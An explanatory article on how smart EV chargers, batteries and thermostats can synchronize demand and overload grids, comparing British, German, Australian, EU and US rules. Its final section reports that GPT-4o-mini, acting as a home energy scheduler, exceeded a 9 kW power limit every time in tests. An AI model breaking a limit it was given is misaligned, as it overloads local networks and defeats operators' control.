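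For batteries, the exception for load controllers matters most. A delay of several minutes would have slowed the kind of switching that disturbed the Dutch grid. But aggregators control many of the home batteries that respond to imbalance prices, and the draft would let those batteries switch without a delay.

### After a power cut or a lost connection

The government also proposes how devices should behave when power returns. A device controlled by a company should cancel its old schedule, wait for new instructions and apply a random delay to any load that continues in the meantime. A device not controlled by a company should wait for a random time before it resumes. Residents who switch something on by hand would not have to wait. If only the network connection fails, the device should carry on as before, so that devices don't all switch at once when a company's server goes down.

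These proposals would begin as voluntary guidance, and the government intends to make them law from 2029. They would reduce the initial surge in demand after an outage but would not prevent the longer surge from heating cold homes.

The delays may also not be random after a restart. A simple device may generate its random numbers from the time it starts up, so if thousands of identical chargers regain power in the same second, they could all draw the same delay and switch on together. A manufacturer can avoid this by including each charger's serial number in the calculation, but can find the fault only by testing many chargers at once.

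### Random timing in other standards

PAS 1878, a 2021 British technical standard for smart appliances, also includes a random delay. The government made the charger rules compatible with the standard but did not require manufacturers to follow all of it.

Under the smart meter standard, the meter can shift the time of the price change, so each home's cheap period can start and end at a slightly different time. A charger that follows the meter's price then starts at a different time from neighbouring chargers without losing any cheap electricity, which is an advantage over a delay in the charger.

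Under IEEE 2030.5, an American standard for communication between utilities and home devices, the utility decides how much randomness to use. Each event it sends can include a random shift of up to an hour in its start time, and another in its duration. A utility could therefore use a short delay for car chargers and a longer one for thermostats returning to their normal settings after a hot afternoon. But the random shift is optional, and if the utility leaves it out, every device receives the same start time.

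## Aggregators and the power limits set by network operators

Assigned start times spread charging better than random delays, but whoever assigns them has to control the chargers and know which ones share a transformer. An aggregator controls the chargers, while the network operator knows which transformer supplies each one. In most places these are separate companies, and each can limit synchronized demand in a way the other can't.

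### How an aggregator moves a fleet

The largest fleet of home devices in the United States belongs to Everyday Electric, which was called Renew Home until October 2026. Everyday Electric (2026) reports that it coordinates more than 6 GW across smart thermostats, electric cars, solar panels and batteries. Earlier in 2026, Latitude Media put the fleet at 8 million devices, most of them thermostats.

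The company reaches homes through equipment they already have. Renew Home (2025) describes building its software into manufacturers' thermostats and water heaters. Smartcar, which the company bought in October 2026, connects cars without extra hardware.

When a utility expects high prices or a shortage of capacity, it typically enters an event in an online portal. Renew Home could call on the enrolled households in as little as five minutes, according to Utility Dive. The thermostats change their settings, and the utility sees the resulting change in demand in the portal.

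Octopus Energy is also the electricity supplier for its fleet of British cars, so it does not have to wait for a request from a utility. Hirth groups its Intelligent Octopus Go tariff with services such as Jedlix, in the Netherlands and France, in which a supplier schedules charging against the wholesale price and gives drivers cheap charging in return. The supplier also knows how much electricity it has bought for each half-hour, so it can match the cars' charging to those purchases.

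Suppose an aggregator controls 200,000 cars that are plugged in from 22:00 to 07:00, and each needs three hours of charging at 7 kW. If they all start at 22:00, they draw 1,400 MW. If the aggregator divides them into three equal groups that charge one after another, they draw about 467 MW all night. At each changeover, it can start one car as another stops, so that total demand hardly changes.

Random groups would also protect most streets. On the example street with 36 cars, each group would have about 12 cars, drawing 84 kW. The transformer has 150 kW to spare, enough for 21 cars, and fewer than one such street in 500 would have more than 21 in the same group. But if the aggregator grouped cars by postcode, all 36 could charge at once, even though the national load would be just as smooth.

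Prices may discourage the aggregator from spreading the cars' charging over nine hours, because that moves some of it out of the cheapest hours. The payments in SSEN's demand diversification service were small compared with the gap between British day and night rates.

### When one mistake reaches every home

An aggregator that can stagger the charging of 200,000 cars could also start them all by accident over the same connection. The change in demand depends on how many cars are already charging. At 23:00, a third are charging and the rest are waiting, so a mistaken start command would add 933 MW and a mistaken stop command would remove 467 MW. Just before 22:00, when none are charging yet, the same start command would add the full 1,400 MW.

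A forecast or data error can change when the fleet charges, even if every device works properly. If the software reads a price list in the wrong time zone, every car charges an hour early. For that hour, the supplier has bought no electricity to cover the 467 MW that the first group draws. Staggering the start times doesn't prevent this, because every start time shifts by the same hour.

In January 2016, The New York Times reported that a software bug had drained the batteries of Nest thermostats and left homes without heating. Nest said the bug came from a December update and did not appear until about two weeks later. The report was about cold homes, not the grid, but when heating fails in many homes at the same time, it can also restart in them at the same time.

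Companies can limit the effect of such faults by updating a few devices first. If an aggregator with a million chargers tries an update on 1% of them and it mistakenly starts them charging, they add at most 70 MW. But a one-week trial would have missed a fault like Nest's. The aggregator can also limit how fast the whole fleet changes its power, using a separate program that the update does not touch. A delay in each charger's firmware would be another safeguard, although Britain's draft rules would let aggregators bypass it.

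Splitting the fleet among several companies limits how much demand a single fault can add. Ten fleets of 100,000 cars might have ten times as many faults as one fleet of a million, but each fault could add at most 700 MW, half of what NESO currently plans for, compared with 7 GW for the single fleet. This limit would not hold if all ten companies rented the same control software or copied their prices from the same faulty source.

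### Fleet size and the largest planned loss

The table compares several fleets with the largest sudden losses that system operators plan for.

| Fleet or planned loss | Power | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Electric, October 2026 | more than 6 GW | capacity the company reports |
| EnergyHub, 24 June 2025 | 0.9 GW | reduction in one heat wave |
| Sunrun, same evening | 0.34 GW | output of customers' batteries |
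| Intelligent Octopus Go, January 2024 | at least 0.9 GW | 125,000 cars, if all charged at 7 kW |
| Britain | 1.4 GW, rising to 1.8 GW | largest planned loss of supply |
| Continental Europe | 3 GW | reserve for sudden imbalances |
| Eastern and western North America | about 3 GW each | largest planned loss of supply |

Energy Central, an industry website, reported the reductions by EnergyHub and Sunrun, two American companies. Their fleets actually delivered these reductions when utilities needed them, and both were well below the planned losses in North America.

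Everyday Electric's 6 GW is about twice the loss that either of the two large American grids plans for. Divided among 8 million devices, it comes to 0.75 kW each, close to the 0.78 kW per home that thermostats in Sacramento cut from demand in 2025. The figure is therefore plausible for a hot afternoon when nearly every home takes part. On a mild day, most air conditioners are already off, so there is little demand to reduce. The homes are also spread across grids that do not share a frequency, so the effect of a fleet-wide fault would be divided among them.

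Demand from air conditioners can fall by 6 GW within a second only if the commands all arrive together. If they arrive evenly over five minutes, demand falls by 1.2 GW a minute, which is steep but gives power stations some time to reduce their output. Batteries are a greater concern because they can switch from full charging to full discharging almost immediately, which changes the balance between supply and demand by twice their rated power.

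Fleets may soon become much larger. ESS News' *Sunrun, Tesla, Renew Home announce plans for 16.8 GW virtual power plant* (2026) describes an agreement to supply utilities and the operators of large data centres. A virtual power plant is a fleet of small devices that together provide the services of a power station. The 16.8 GW is a maximum for three companies' devices combined, so a fault at one company need not affect all of it, but it could if the companies send their commands through one shared system.

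### Britain's planned licence

DESNZ, the British energy department, acknowledges that companies controlling home devices have not had to meet sector rules on cyber security. In August 2026, the UK government settled the main terms of a licence for these companies. It planned to bring the licensing regulations before Parliament that autumn and open applications in March 2027. Controlling devices without a licence or an exemption would become an offence in March 2028.

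The licence covers private car chargers, car batteries, electric heating and home batteries. A company needs the licence if it creates the signal that controls a device or changes that signal to alter what the device does. A company that signs the contract with the household also needs it, even if another company sends the signals.

The government distinguishes three kinds of message:

- An instruction sets a schedule, such as "start charging at 01:00".
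- A constraint sets a limit, such as no more than 5 kW between 17:00 and 19:00.
- An incentive gives the device information, such as a list of prices, and leaves the schedule to the device.

Companies need a load control licence to send instructions or constraints, but not to send incentives. A supplier can therefore publish one price list for a million homes without this licence, although that list can synchronize their demand as effectively as an instruction.

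Licensed controllers would have to check how their commands could affect devices and the electricity system, use validated data and look for irregularities. A sensible check would catch a price list in the wrong time zone. Local overloads are harder to catch, and some companies objected that they cannot see network conditions. The government replied that they must take reasonable steps against foreseeable risks, not prevent every bad outcome. An aggregator that does not know which cars charge through the same transformer could argue that an overload there was not foreseeable.

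Controllers would also have to join the Grid Code and the Distribution Code, the technical rules for using the national and local networks. The government leaves the specific requirements to the bodies that run those codes, which had not drafted them as of August 2026. The requirements could limit how fast a fleet changes its power or make controllers report its schedule. Reporting would give NESO a fuller view of flexible demand. Until such requirements exist, joining the codes does little to prevent herding.

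Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the UK government describes it, the strictest cyber-security duties apply to companies that could control at least 300 MW, roughly a fifth of the loss NESO plans for. About 43,000 7 kW chargers would reach that threshold. Smaller licensed companies would have 18 months from March 2028 to meet a lower standard.

The UK government was considering whether to exempt small load controllers from licensing, with a threshold of 1, 5, 10 or 35 MW. It expects a failure at one such company to be local and short, but acknowledges that the risk is greater where the devices are close together. A criterion based on location would be too complicated for the first phase.

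Even the lowest threshold, 1 MW, is high relative to the capacity of local equipment. The 36 chargers on the example street draw about 0.25 MW, so a company below the threshold could control every charger on three such streets. The highest threshold could also matter nationally if exempt companies act alike. Forty companies of 35 MW each control 1,400 MW in total, and they could all respond to the same price even if they have different owners.

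### Market duties in Australia, the EU and the United States

In December 2024, the Australian Energy Market Commission, which sets the wholesale market's rules, made it easier for fleets of home devices to join the market's schedule. From 2027, fleets that opt in will submit bids and follow the system operator's instructions. For fleets that stay out, the commission is relying on better monitoring and forecasting of how demand responds to prices.

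A bid shows the operator in advance what a fleet will do at each price. Suppose a fleet offers to charge at 300 MW if the price is below 20 dollars per megawatt-hour, and not to charge otherwise. The operator can then account for the 300 MW when it sets the price. Without a bid, it has to predict the fleet's response from past behaviour.

European Union law makes aggregators financially responsible for the imbalances they cause. This discourages them from changing a fleet's power use without warning, but they pay only after the grid has dealt with the imbalance. The rule can also encourage companies to respond to imbalance prices, and Dutch batteries caused trouble by doing so too quickly. In March 2025, the EU Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators sent the European Commission a proposed network code for demand response, with common rules on how fleets qualify to sell services and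 how companies exchange data with network operators.

Since 2020, Order 2222 of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has required regional market operators to open their markets to groups of small devices totaling at least 100 kW. A fleet that takes part must meet the market's rules on metering, bids and coordination with the local utility. Participation is voluntary, so a fleet that only follows retail tariffs, or works for a single utility, can shift a lot of demand without submitting a bid.

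These market duties don't directly limit the load on a street transformer. An aggregator can bid accurately, follow the system operator's instructions and pay for every imbalance while 36 of its cars overload the same transformer.

### Germany's guaranteed minimum power

Germany gives local network operators direct control over large home devices. Section 14a of the Energy Industry Act covers private car chargers, heat pumps, air conditioning and home battery charging, if the device's connection exceeds 4.2 kW. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, set the detailed rules in its decision *Festlegung zur Durchführung der netzorientierten Steuerung von steuerbaren Verbrauchseinrichtungen und steuerbaren Netzanschlüssen* (2023). They apply to most such devices that started operating in 2024 or later, whether or not the owner has an aggregator. In return, the network operator may not delay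 or refuse a connection for lack of capacity.

The operator limits power when too much current, or voltage outside the permitted range, endangers the local network. It has to establish this danger from up-to-date measurements. It can use readings taken every minute at 15% of the connections in the area, or at 7% if it also measures the transformer's outgoing cables.

Once measurements show a problem, the operator should send the signal within five minutes. The signal goes through the company that runs the meters to a control unit in the home, and the device must comply without delay. The operator has to treat all controllable devices in the area alike and may reduce their power only as far and for as long as necessary.

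Each device can still draw at least 4.2 kW. For heat pumps and air conditioners rated above 11 kW, the minimum is instead 40% of their rating. The limits do not affect the rest of the household's electricity use.

A resident can choose to receive one limit for all the devices together and let an energy management system divide it. Unless a large heat pump or air conditioner is involved, the guaranteed minimum is then

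minimum power = 4.2 kW + (number of devices − 1) × g × 4.2 kW

The factor g is included because a home's devices rarely all run at full power together. It is 0.8 for two devices, 0.75 for three and 0.45 for nine or more. A home with a charger and a heat pump therefore keeps about 7.6 kW, and one that also has a battery keeps 10.5 kW. On a cold night, the software could give most of this to the heat pump and charge the car later.

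### What 4.2 kW does to a street

If the example street were in Germany and all 36 cars started at 00:30, the limit would cut their total load from 252 to 151 kW, almost exactly the transformer's spare capacity. A charge that takes three hours at 7 kW takes five at 4.2 kW, so the cars would finish at 05:30 instead of 03:30, a delay few drivers would notice.

The guaranteed minimum also means the limit can fail on a street with enough devices. In Hirth's German simulation, 50 price-responsive cars with 11 kW chargers can together draw 550 kW. Reduced to 4.2 kW each, they still draw 210 kW, more than the street's winter peak of 143 kW without those cars. Heat pumps have their own guaranteed minimum, which adds to this load.

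The rules therefore do not remove the need for larger transformers. If an operator has to intervene and expects to do so again, it must look for a remedy immediately and include the area in its network expansion plans. Stadtwerke Bamberg (2025), a municipal utility in Bavaria, describes the limits as a temporary measure until the network is expanded.

Ending a reduction can cause a second overload if every car on the street returns to full power at once. The rules require a gradual return to prevent this. For example, the operator could release nine of the 36 cars at a time, each adding 2.8 kW. It would have to wait before releasing more if the transformer was still near its limit.

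Operators without the necessary measurements can reduce devices' power as a precaution until the end of 2028, but only for two hours a day and for no more than 24 months in any one area. Two hours may not be enough to prevent an overload. If the example street's cars charge at 4.2 kW from 00:30 to 02:30, each receives 8.4 of the 21 kWh it needs. If they then all return to 7 kW, they draw 252 kW for another 1.8 hours, so the overload starts later and lasts 1.8 hours instead of three.

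### How the German limit affects aggregators and the wider grid

The network operator's limit takes priority over any conflicting command from the market, even for devices that belong to an aggregator's fleet or provide reserve power to the grid. If an aggregator promises to absorb surplus wind power by charging 10,000 cars at 11 kW, and network operators reduce all of them to 4.2 kW, the aggregator can absorb only 42 of the promised 110 MW. The supplier also receives no adjustment to its energy account for electricity it bought but its customers could not use.

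This gives both companies a reason to avoid streets where the grid is congested, if they know which ones those are. Since March 2025, operators have had to publish their interventions by postcode, including the number of devices, the average reduction and the duration. These monthly figures help an aggregator learn which areas are often congested, but not predict which transformer will reach capacity on a given night.

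The limit offers little protection for grid frequency. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, describes it as a purely local tool that only the responsible network operator may use. Five minutes is also far too slow to counter a sudden start, which can cause damage within seconds.

If one price signal overloads many streets at once, network operators could all reduce charging power at the same time. If 100,000 cars started charging at 11 kW at midnight and their network operators reduced them all to 4.2 kW around 00:05, national demand would drop by 680 MW. That is well below continental Europe's 3 GW reserve, but the number of controllable cars is growing. Differences between operators' measurement and communication systems would probably spread the reductions over several minutes.

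### The payment and the first years

Households receive a lower network charge in return for being controllable, according to the supplier Ohra Energie. When the regulator announced the rules in 2023, it put the flat-rate reduction at 110 to 190 euros a year, depending on the area. A household receives the same reduction however often the operator intervenes. A payment for each intervention might discourage operators from intervening often, but the rules rely instead on the duty to look for a permanent remedy.

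Households can combine the flat-rate reduction with network charges that vary by time of day. Hirth objects that these charges synchronize devices. In 2025, the German science news service idw published a similar warning that the charges must not overload the network by making more devices run at once. If they do overload it, a household could receive one discount for charging at midnight and another for letting the operator slow that charging down.

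The rules have been difficult to put into practice. Fraunhofer CINES (2025), a German research group, says the regulator left many short-term questions open, including how the control signal should reach the device and which methods of estimating the network's state are acceptable. Older equipment will also limit the rules' effect for years. Chargers and heat pumps from before 2024 that already had a reduced network charge join the system by 2029, while most others from that time join only if their owners choose to.

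### Flexible connection limits in Australia

Australian network operators developed a similar tool for the opposite problem. On sunny days, rooftop solar panels can export so much electricity that the voltage in a street rises too high. Operators used to guard against this with a low fixed limit on exports, which applied even when the network had plenty of spare capacity.

SA Power Networks, the network operator in South Australia, now offers an export limit that changes with local conditions. A home with this flexible limit may export between 1.5 and 10 kW, compared with 1.5 kW per phase under a fixed limit. The operator sets the flexible limit based on its estimate of spare capacity in that part of the network, so the limit falls mainly around midday on mild, sunny days, when panels produce a lot and few homes need cooling.

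The solar inverter receives the limit over the internet, usually in five-minute steps, through an Australian version of the IEEE 2030.5 standard. If the connection fails, the inverter falls back to a limit of 1.5 kW. Households receive no separate payment, but in return they can export more for most of the year than a fixed limit would allow.

The flexible limit is more precise than the German one because it can take many values and can be applied before an overload occurs. But it depends more on communication. If a server failure made 100,000 homes cut their exports from 5 kW to a fallback limit of 1.5 kW at the same time, the grid would lose 350 MW of supply. Letting each inverter keep its last limit for a random time before falling back would spread out the loss, but could briefly overload the local network.

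The South Australian limits apply to exports, so they do not stop cars from charging in the same cheap hour. The standard can also carry limits on how much power a home draws from the grid. If a transformer has 150 kW to spare and 36 homes want to charge cars, an equal limit would give each home about 4.2 kW, the same as in Germany. If only 15 cars are plugged in, the operator could let them all charge at 7 kW and change the limits when more arrive. Such limits can protect the transformer better than the German rules but protect the driver less, because they need not guarantee a minimum for the car.

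### Two Dutch charges compared

A network operator can also charge more for electricity when the network is full and let households decide how much to use. The two Dutch experiments that Hirth reviewed show that the design of these charges matters a lot.

At public charging stations in Utrecht, the price of charging rose and fell with the load on the transformer, and congestion time fell by about a fifth. A transformer that can't withstand the remaining congestion also needs a hard power limit, because drivers can still choose to pay the higher price.

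In the trial with 600 households, a new peak formed after 02:00 because every driver knew that the fee ended then. That version of the fee ended at the same time for every home, regardless of the transformer's load. Different end times for each home would have spread the new peak, while a fee that followed the transformer's load would have stayed in force until enough cars had finished charging. Software can follow either kind of fee more easily than a driver with a timer can.

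### An agent that belongs to no aggregator

A language-model agent can control a charger through free software on a resident's own computer, using prices that anyone can download. Nobody sells the charger's flexibility to a market, and no company knows its schedule. The table shows which British and German rules would apply to this agent and to similar ones. The British column reflects the exemption proposed in August 2026.

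| Who runs the agent | British load control licence | German power limit |
|---|---|---|
| The resident, on a home computer | Not required | Applies |
| A company that only lowers the resident's bill | Not required | Applies |
| A company that sells flexibility or works for a trader | Required | Applies |
| An electricity supplier that trades on the wholesale market | Required | Applies |

The second row leaves the largest gap. The proposed British exemption covers companies that control devices only for the consumer's benefit, as long as they do not trade on wholesale markets, provide services to network or system operators, or contract with a trader for the use of those devices. The exemption depends on why a company controls the devices and does not limit how many it controls. A company whose language model scheduled a million chargers from published prices could therefore be exempt while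 controlling 7 GW, five times the largest loss NESO plans for.

The UK government sees less need to regulate such a company because it offers no direct flexibility benefit to the electricity system. That is a reason not to burden a thermostat maker that improves its own product, but the government overlooks that a device can disturb the grid without anyone selling its services. The separate 300 MW cyber-security threshold might still cover a large company, depending on whether this kind of control counts under the final law.

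The market duties in Australia, the EU and the United States would not bind the agent on the resident's computer either, because it submits no bids. They could affect it indirectly through the household's supplier, which must pay if it buys too little electricity for the hours the agent chooses. This gives the supplier a reason to predict what its customers' agents will do, but it cannot stop them.

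The German limit works because it applies to the device, whatever software sends the command. If the network operator had limited a charger to 4.2 kW and an agent told it to draw 11 kW, the charger would have to stay within the limit. Australia's flexible export limits similarly apply to the inverter, and Britain's random delay applies to the charger.

A language model could still weaken the German limit if the resident let it act as the energy management system. It would then receive one combined limit for the charger and heat pump, such as 7.6 kW, and have to keep them within it. In the tests of home scheduling, GPT-4o-mini exceeded a 9 kW limit every time. The resident can avoid this risk by choosing direct control, in which each device receives its own limit, or by having conventional software enforce the combined limit.

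Agents' reactions to a limit can also cause herding. Suppose 36 agents on one street learn at 00:35 that charging has slowed to 4.2 kW. Each might stop charging and wait for the next-cheapest hour, such as 03:00. The transformer would have spare capacity until then, when all the cars would start charging together and overload it again. The agents would do better to keep charging at the reduced power, which is enough to fill the cars by 05:40.
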